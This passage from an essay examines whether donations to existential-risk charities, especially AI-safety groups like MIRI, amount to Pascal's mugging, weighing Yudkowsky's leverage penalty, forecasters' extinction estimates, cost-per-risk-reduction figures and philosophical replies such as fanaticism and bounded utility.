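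Yudkowsky complained that Pat's method would rule out anyone who tried to do something important for the first time. Pat could remind people who are right, just as easily as people who are wrong, that being wrong feels just like being right. When Pat cited research on overconfidence, Yudkowsky mentioned a study that found 88% of participants overconfident but couldn't show this for the other 12%. He had practised making estimates and checked the results, and he didn't think matching the best tenth of undergraduates was a very ambitious goal.

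Pat replies that nobody who buys a lottery ticket, including the winner, can give a good reason to expect to win. This is a strong answer, because Yudkowsky chose his example after he had succeeded, and it doesn't show how often such confidence is justified. For that, we would need to hear from everyone who gave their own story a 10% chance. Forecasting tournaments keep records of this kind, which show that some people are reliably better than others, as Yudkowsky would expect, but also that a careful average of many forecasts beats nearly every individual, as Lewis would expect.

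Yudkowsky's better argument is about incentives. Amateurs can rarely beat the stock market because professionals get rich by finding mispriced shares, and their trading corrects the price. But no grantmaker loses a bonus when an important problem goes unfunded, so the small number of people working on a danger is only weak evidence that experts have examined it and found it unimportant. This counts in favour of obscure charities, though it shows only that good opportunities can go unnoticed, not that a particular person has found one. *Book review* (2017), a review of *Inadequate Equilibria* on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts that harmful incentives are common but adds that people who claim to spot such problems should have decent evidence that they are above average.

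The writer in the dialogue is also in a different position from a donor. The younger Yudkowsky tells Pat that he has private information, because he knows the book he is trying to write. The founder of a charity may likewise understand a plan in ways she can't yet explain. A donor lacks that knowledge and sees many equally confident founders, so their general record should influence her more than it influences any of them. The writer could also find out at little risk whether he was right, because he worked on the story in his spare time, would have given up if it hadn't worked, and had readers to tell him whether it was any good. A donor may never learn whether a charity made extinction less likely.

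### Doubting only the evidence

Yudkowsky had already warned against accepting a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ without question and then dismissing the evidence as overconfident. Suppose, with invented figures, the evidence for a charity's claim seems a million times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. If you allow a 1% chance that somebody has misjudged the evidence, and that it would have turned up either way, the likelihood ratio falls to about 100. If you also allow a 1% chance that somebody has miscalculated the prior, and that the right figure is 1 in 1,000, the prior rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 10⁻⁵.

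| What you doubt | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Only the evidence | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 100 | 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Only the prior | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁶ | 10 to 1 in favour |
| Both | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Nothing the charity does will convince someone who doubts only the evidence, while someone who doubts only the prior is nearly convinced already. Doubting both even-handedly leads to a conclusion far from either of these, and the charity still has a good deal to prove.

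It can be reasonable to trust the prior more than the evidence. In a lottery we know how many tickets there are, so we are right to suspect a stranger who rings to say we have won. Yudkowsky accepted this about lotteries. But we have less reason to trust the leverage prior, because it depends on a guess about how many people will ever live and on a disputed theory of how to reason about your own place among them.

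Yudkowsky found the same one-sidedness in a common way of estimating whether a plan will succeed. Pat estimates a story's chance of success by asking for the main things that have to go right, giving them chances of 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%, and multiplying these to get 5%. Adding more steps would lower the answer further. Yudkowsky objected that the steps aren't independent, since an enthusiastic writer is also likely to write faster, and that the story could succeed even if a step failed. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he made the same criticism of people who list everything that must go right before an effort can matter but none of the alternative routes to success. A donor can use such a list to find a plan's weak points, but the product is unreliable unless she has also counted the ways the plan could recover.

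### Fermi's ten per cent

Another of his reasons, from the same post, is a test of any proposed rule for thinking about enormous stakes. He asks what would happen if the planet really were in danger, and he rejects the rule if it would lead us to do nothing. His example is a conversation between three physicists in early 1939.

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. When he later heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, he realised that the split might release more neutrons and start a chain reaction, perhaps making a bomb possible. He asked Isidor Rabi to persuade Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it, and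 that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

Yudkowsky thought Fermi should never have said ten per cent, because nothing in physics suggested a number that low. He didn't conclude that Fermi should have multiplied a small probability by a large impact. He suspected that Fermi was playing the part of the sceptical senior scientist and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. He added, from memory and without a source, that Fermi had said nuclear energy was fifty years away about two years before building the first reactor.

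Fermi comes across better in the historical record than in this conversation. We have only Szilard's side of it, from his *Reminiscences* (1968), published after his death. According to the full account in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. He also set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard, by contrast, had recently given up. On 21 December 1938, before he heard that uranium had been split, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. Even after the news revived his hopes and fears, he wrote that it might lead "perhaps to atomic bombs", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

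There were also physical reasons for doubt. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons on 3 March 1939, and Fermi saw them too after borrowing their neutron source, but this didn't prove that a chain reaction was possible. Fermi later explained that slightly different numbers could have made one impossible. He, Szilard and Herbert Anderson then tested a mixture of uranium and water, and were inclined to think it would sustain a reaction until a visitor, George Placzek, showed them they were wrong. Szilard then thought of using graphite instead of water. Anderson, who helped build the first reactor, recalled that it ran on 2 December 1942.

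Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may still have been too low, but the outcome alone can't show that, because things with a ten per cent chance do happen. Fermi and Szilard mainly disagreed about precautions. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and keeping the work secret. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard as saying that he and Fermi rarely disagreed on scientific or technical matters. So the story supports Rabi's view that ten per cent was enough to act on more than it supports Yudkowsky's claim that Fermi made the number up.

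The case doesn't refute Lewis either. Szilard's evidence passed the test of persuading other experts. Fermi reproduced the result, a French group published the same finding within weeks, and Albert Einstein grasped the implications as soon as Szilard and Eugene Wigner explained them to him that summer. Physicists who followed Lewis's advice would have changed their minds in time if they could see the evidence, but Szilard's plan for secrecy would have hidden it from most of them. This is a problem for any charity that works on dangerous technology, because the evidence that would convince donors may be evidence it shouldn't publish.

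### The cost of false alarms

Szilard's warning is famous because the danger was real. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still uses the episode, in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. A fair test of a rule must also include warnings that came to nothing, and Yudkowsky gave one himself. Bouchard (2026), in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, recalls that in 1999 Yudkowsky predicted a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, with at least a 70% chance of human extinction. His remedy was to build a friendly AI as fast as possible. A donor who believed him would have paid to speed up a technology that his institute now wants to stop.

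Because money is limited, a rule that never rejects a true warning can also let a catastrophe happen. Suppose that 1,000 people each warn of a different catastrophe, that one of them is right, and that donors have $1 billion. If preventing the real catastrophe costs $50 million and donors fund everyone equally, each person gets $1 million, which is too little. Now suppose that donors require evidence that is available for 90% of true warnings but only 1% of false ones. They will fund about ten false warnings and have a 90% chance of also funding the true one, with roughly $90 million for each, which is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

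Yudkowsky saw part of this problem when he advised against panicking over every large danger with a 0.01% chance, because there would be dozens of them and no time left for the likely ones. His test is useful for exposing rules that no evidence could satisfy. It counts against the leverage penalty in the case of Pascal's Muggle, who must reject good physics because it would let humanity affect a googolplex lives, but not in the case of a future of 10⁸⁰ life-centuries, where ordinary evidence can overcome the prior.

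### What a careful donor can keep

Yudkowsky had an interest in the answer because he did research at MIRI, which depended on donations. That is a reason to be especially suspicious of the passage in *Being Half-Rational* where he wrote that if a complicated argument implied that nobody should work on making AI friendly, the silliness of the conclusion was enough to make the argument suspect. Anyone could use that principle to protect a project they already believe in. But his interest doesn't make his other arguments wrong, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check the one about doubting only the evidence. In the same post, he rejected the easiest appeal for a fundraiser in his position, that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance justifies a donation.

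The useful part of the penalty for a donor is the habit of asking for evidence in proportion to the claim. Her own place on Earth already accounts for most of what is surprising about a vast future, so she should apply this habit to the charity's claims about itself. A charity that says its work will reduce a danger is claiming more than one that says only that the danger exists, and a charity that says nobody else can do that work is claiming even more. Each further claim needs its own evidence. If the charity raises its estimate of future lives from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵², that gives her no new reason to think its work will succeed.

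She can also pay for the evidence. To look for the neutrons, Szilard had to rent a gram of radium. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. A less wealthy friend, an inventor, listened to the explanation and lent him $2,000. The inventor didn't have to believe in atomic bombs to think the experiment was worth the money, because once Szilard had the radium and the equipment, he needed only an afternoon to find out whether the neutrons were there.

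## How small are the chances on which existential-risk charities depend?

A donor to an existential-risk charity has at least three chances to consider. The largest is the chance that the danger is real and will destroy humanity if nobody does more about it. The second is the chance that the combined efforts of everyone working on the danger will prevent the catastrophe. The smallest by far is the chance that one more donation will decide the outcome. A supporter and a critic may agree about all three, even if the supporter quotes the first and the critic quotes the last.

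### An example with numbers

People have published more estimates for AI than for most other dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and 89 experts, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the experts put it at 3%, as quoted in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so a donor can't yet use their records to decide which group to believe.

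Estimates are higher when the question is broader. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Such a catastrophe could still leave billions of survivors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of doom ranging from under 0.01% to 99.9%.

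To work out the other two chances, a donor needs an estimate of how much a given sum reduces the risk. *Introducing Impact List* describes a site that ranks wealthy philanthropists by how many lives their donations save. A commenter from ALLFED quotes its figure for AI safety, which is $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. At that rate, $3 billion would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and $5,000 would lower it by 1 in 240 million.

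If the danger is 3%, the $3 billion removes a twelfth of it. The second column of the table assumes that the same money would also remove a twelfth of a 0.38% danger.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| A $3 billion effort prevents it | 1 in 400 | 1 in 3,200 |
| A $5,000 donation prevents it | 1 in 240 million | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| Present lives saved by the donation, in expectation | 33 | 4 |

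A health charity would save one life with the same $5,000. On these figures, the existential-risk donation does more good even if the donor ignores everyone not yet born, so the case for it doesn't depend on 10⁵² future people.

The middle row is the weak point. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumes that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the danger, though its author, a first-year student, admits that nobody has measured this. The author says the work of some 1,100 researchers might lower the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on that assumption. According to a warning at the top of the post, it gave a group of forecasters' estimate of AI catastrophe as 0.75% when their published figure was 25%, and other numbers in it are probably wrong too.

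The forecaster Nuño Sempere took a different approach in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which was published in 2026 but written several years earlier. He guessed that the whole AI safety community had lowered the risk by between 0.01% and 2%, then divided the community's cost by that reduction to get between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point. The Impact List figure works out at $120 million, which is within this range, but the range is so wide that $5,000 could save anywhere from three to 2,200 present lives in expectation.

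Dividing a field's achievements by its cost also gives the *average* effect of the money, and a new donor's money probably has a smaller effect. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000.

A danger can be serious enough for a government to act on without being a donor's best option, because a donor also has to consider what else her money could buy. The economist Charles Jones, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), argues that even a 1% risk from AI would justify very large spending. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of the country's output per head. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected to the same reasoning, saying that GiveWell's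 charities save lives for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less than the agencies' figure.

### Yudkowsky's medium-sized chances

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. He argued that humanity would soon have to deal with advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, so if one plan had only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, some other plan should have a larger one.

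Yudkowsky named a threshold in an argument about Anna Salamon's talk, the source of the estimate of eight lives per dollar. A critic had said that the case for MIRI rested on a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving seven billion people. Before checking the recording, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it claimed no better odds than that, because he doesn't take on long-term projects with so low a chance of success, although he sometimes avoids dangers that are just as unlikely. He thought that if no existential-risk project had better odds, somebody should start one that did.

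The slides multiplied four probabilities: an 80% chance that somebody would eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill us without safeguards, a 40% chance that we would manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason we did. The product is nearly 8%, which the talk gave as 7%. Yudkowsky disagreed with some of the inputs but thought a 7% chance was a perfectly sane reason to act, since people start internet companies on such odds.

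The critic replied that the 30% was far too high for a donor to MIRI, because the figure would have to be the chance that humanity survives if MIRI gets the money and dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky had argued that even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, their work would probably owe something to MIRI. That may be true, but an organisation can contribute to a success that would have happened without it, so the critic was right that a donor needs to know the chance that the money decides whether humanity survives.

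Yudkowsky answered that the rule against tiny chances applies to whole projects. If a project has a serious chance of saving the world, each extra dollar will inevitably account for only a tiny part of that chance, and he didn't consider this a Pascal's wager. He reserved that term for cases where the entire route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and somebody uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

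Whether the effort in the $3 billion example passes the 1 in 2,000 test depends on whose estimate is used. It has a 1 in 400 chance of preventing extinction under the experts' estimate, which passes, and 1 in 3,200 under the superforecasters', which fails. The result also depends on what counts as one project. If another $3 billion were equally effective, the superforecasters' figure would rise to about 1 in 1,600 and the combined effort would pass, although each dollar would do no more good than before. A threshold like this is a reasonable guide for choosing a career, because it limits the risk of a lifetime of work that achieves nothing. It is harder to use as a test of whether a donation is worthwhile.

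### Engines, roads and elections

Gregory Lewis thinks worries about Pascal's mugging are misplaced for any chance above about one in a million, because people already take precautions against risks that small and nobody calls them gullible. An airliner's engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one in a million flights crash fatally as a result. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. We would think less of a pilot who skipped the planning, even though that pilot would almost certainly land safely.

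Lewis also noted that the size of a chance depends on how you divide the activity. He estimated that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who ignored all risks of that size would never look, and over fifty years of crossing once a day would have a 13% chance of being hit. He therefore suggested counting a chance as respectable if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the activity. The $5,000 donation alone doesn't reach that threshold, but a $1.2 million grant does, by the Impact List estimate. Lewis accepted that a different rule might be right for a chance of 10⁻⁶⁰.

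Voting is the usual example of a worthwhile action with a tiny chance of success. In an election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, depending on how close the election is. If the better party would benefit 15 million people by $100 each, a vote is worth at least $150 to the country. A commenter on Lewis's post added that in a larger election the chance falls roughly in proportion to the number of people affected, so the value of a vote stays about the same. The leverage penalty imposes the same cancellation on the mugger, so somebody who accepts the penalty can still have good reason to vote.

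The same commenter thought a probability is Pascalian when somebody has more or less made it up, so that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. We can trust even very small probabilities based on election results or records of asteroid impacts, but we have no such record of a charity's effect on extinction. Votes are also certain to settle the election, whereas there may be no amount of money that would settle whether humanity survives.

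### When the danger is likely and you can't help

A high risk of extinction doesn't by itself answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, because what matters is the chance that you make a difference. One writer on the EA Forum illustrated this with a story. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says that he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the stranger is almost certainly lying, so giving him your wallet would almost certainly not change the outcome.

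The writer still thought readers had a good enough chance of averting an AI disaster, because each reader is only a few introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Millions of other people are just as close to these leaders, so this is weak evidence that any particular reader can change what the leaders do.

In Balfour's pub example, Pascal thought the plague far less likely than experts think extinction by AI is, but he gave the pint a one in a million chance of stopping the plague if it was real. In the AI example, the $5,000 donation has about a one in 7 million chance of stopping the danger if it is real, which is lower than the pint's chance. Overall, the donation is about 4 million times as likely as the pint to save humanity, but only because the danger is so much more probable. A charity with strong evidence for a danger but weak evidence that its work helps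 has therefore answered only part of Balfour's challenge.

The rest of the dialogue raises a different difficulty, that any action might do harm. Pascal answers the warning about the peace envoy with another story. In his story, the shop on the envoy's route uses a calming blue in its packaging, so buying from it might help keep it open, and some future leader who shops there might be less likely to make a rash decision. The stranger admires the story but isn't persuaded, and says that Pascal might even have to commit murder if the calculation favoured it.

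A charity faces a milder version of this problem, because its work can do harm. Sempere noted that people connected with the AI safety community helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* quoted the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which a small AI project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, that effect has a 70% chance of being good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of making things worse. Unlike Pascal with his groceries, a donor can often tell which is more likely by looking at what the charity does.

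### What survival is worth

Balfour's Pascal accounted only roughly for the chance of later extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued much more thoroughly that the usual calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction.

Suppose the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, and a century of human life has value *v*. People who survive this century can then expect another 1/*r* centuries, counting the one in which extinction finally comes, so their future is worth *v*/*r*. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *r*. The gain is therefore:

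*r* × *v*/*r* = *v*

That is one century's worth of life, whatever the value of *r*. A higher risk makes the danger more urgent but also shortens the future we would be saving, and the two effects cancel.

If the risk is 20% a century and each century has 10 billion lives, survivors can expect five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The $5,000 donation, which has a 1 in 240 million chance, then saves about 200 lives. With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, it would save 42 million. Thorstad also thinks the usual figures are based on too large a population, since people may choose to have fewer children than the planet could support.

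He also objects to calling a reduction in risk small when it applies to the whole future. A billion years contains ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving them all, the average risk must be below about 2 in a million per century. So a charity that claimed to raise our chance of lasting a billion years from zero to 1 in 100 million would be claiming to make the world almost perfectly safe.

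Thorstad disputes the arithmetic because he doubts that most of the usual moral reasons for helping people alive today would be strong enough if charities could instead save future lives for fourteen cents each.

The standard reply is that Sagan's time of perils will end, so the future could be very long even if this century is dangerous. A donor who relies on that reply needs evidence that the risk will fall, as well as evidence about the charity. Without evidence that the risk will fall, 200 lives for $5,000 is still far better than a health charity can do, but an existential-risk charity a few hundred times less effective than the Impact List figure would do worse than the health charity.

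### After "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky later lost his confidence that good chances existed. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem and that doubling our chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%". In the last answer, he pretends that the post is an April Fool's joke. According to a comment he endorsed, only the title and that answer were jokes.

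He suggested that people who had lost hope should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Any project that doubles those odds adds one bit of dignity, however low they were. This measure might keep people working when success seems out of reach, but it is a poor guide to how much good they do. The table shows the effect of doubling the odds from different starting points.

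| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.62% (superforecasters) | 99.81% | 0.19 |
| 97% (experts) | 98.5% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 |

All six projects earn one bit of dignity, but the project that starts from even odds does over 100,000 times as much good as the one that starts from a one-in-a-million chance. Extreme pessimism therefore weakens the case for giving almost as surely as extreme optimism does.

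One reader said that people had been right to reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging when the chances of success were respectable, but that the comparison was fair if the chances were as low as the post implied. The reader put the limit for a project on this scale at around 1 in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if Yudkowsky still thought the chance of success was over 1%. The reader also said that spending $10 billion to lower the chance of 10 billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 costs $10,000 a life, which is worse than buying mosquito nets unless future people count. Another reader had already compared joining an effort that will probably succeed to voting, but said that if the effort as a whole is almost sure to fail, everyone in it is a victim of Pascal's mugging.

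Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered that the rule against tiny chances is for choosing *between* ways of helping the long-term future. He thought it made sense to neglect supervolcanoes if engineered plagues are much more likely to kill everyone, but not to give up because humanity's chance of surviving is only 1 in 100. He agreed that giving up would be right if the chance were low enough, but thought it was nowhere near that low.

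Yudkowsky still refused to appeal to the size of the payoff. In the post, he criticised people who bet everything on an unlikely scheme because they think only the worlds where it works are worth anything. They usually do this more than once. Someone who makes five such assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 100,000. He advised people to work on the problem as it really was, so that they could take advantage of a lucky surprise.

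This is consistent with his rejection of Pascalian reasoning, but it abandons the premise that made the rejection easy, which was that a better plan must exist. If the best available plan has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, then under his old rule, he shouldn't start. It isn't clear that his estimate was that low. "0%" could be a rounded 0.2%, which is 1 in 500, though he also wrote that even a scheme with a 0.1% chance would be an improvement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports his estimate of doom as over 95%, which could leave a few per cent chance of survival.

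Donors don't have to share his pessimism, and the experts and superforecasters in the tournament didn't. But a donor who gives to MIRI because she trusts his judgement about the danger should notice that, at least in 2022, his view of the chances of success was almost as bleak. MIRI's campaign for a halt is consistent with that view, since a political solution might have better odds than a technical one.

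### Other ways to refuse the mugger

The leverage penalty is only one answer to the mugging, and some of the others treat these charities differently. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every option is hard to accept. Suppose you are certain to save some lives, and somebody offers to multiply the number enormously in return for lowering your chance of success by 1%. That trade seems good, and so does the next one like it. After 2,000 such trades, you have a chance of about 1 in 500 million of saving an unimaginable number of people, and otherwise you save nobody. You must either accept this final gamble, refuse one of the trades however large the gain, or say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series isn't.

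Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff can be better than a modest payoff that is certain. He argues that people who reject it must either treat almost identical probabilities very differently or let their choices depend on what happened in distant times and places that they can't affect. Fanaticism leaves the charity's expected value intact, but offers no protection against a rival who names a larger payoff.

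Another answer is bounded utility, the limit on value that de Blanc's proof led many people to accept. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of valuing a world with *n* good lives at 1 − 1/*n*², which never reaches 1. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it also makes a guaranteed world of ten people, worth 0.99, better than a 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 people, worth 0.9. Few people would accept a limit that strict. On the experts' figures, the $5,000 donation does more good than giving to a health charity as long as saving humanity is worth more than saving 240 million lives separately. That is far fewer than the number of people now alive, so a limit on value would have to be very strict to change the result.

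A third option is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. Petra Kosonen argues that this doesn't defeat the case for trying to improve the far future. Much depends on whether the cut-off applies to one gift or to the whole effort, as it did for Lewis's pedestrian. In a series of posts on the EA Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo struggled to think of a rule that would count against the main existential-risk projects without also counting against seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He called this "sheltering in the herd". But he thought it would be naive to conclude that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance were one in a quadrillion.

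*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* observes that people have said little about where a cut-off should be and why. A commenter on Kokotajlo's series suggested linking the cut-off to humanity's resources. If the world might spend $70 billion on existential risk, that would pay for ten million grants of $7,000, so a grant with a 1 in 10 million chance of success seems a good use of money. If each grant's chance were one in a trillion, the world could spend all of that money and still almost certainly achieve nothing.

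Sempere's upper limit on the cost of reducing risk rests on a similar idea. He imagined up to 100 million people working for decades to remove a danger that would otherwise certainly kill everyone, and put the cost at roughly $3 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. If a charity needs more money than this for the same reduction, its solution wouldn't work even if all of humanity adopted it. At this limit, a $5,000 donation has a 1 in 6 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

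Both columns of the AI example pass. The illustration often used with Bostrom's argument, in which a billion dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, fails by a factor of more than 3,000. At that price, removing one percentage point of risk would cost about ten years of world economic output.
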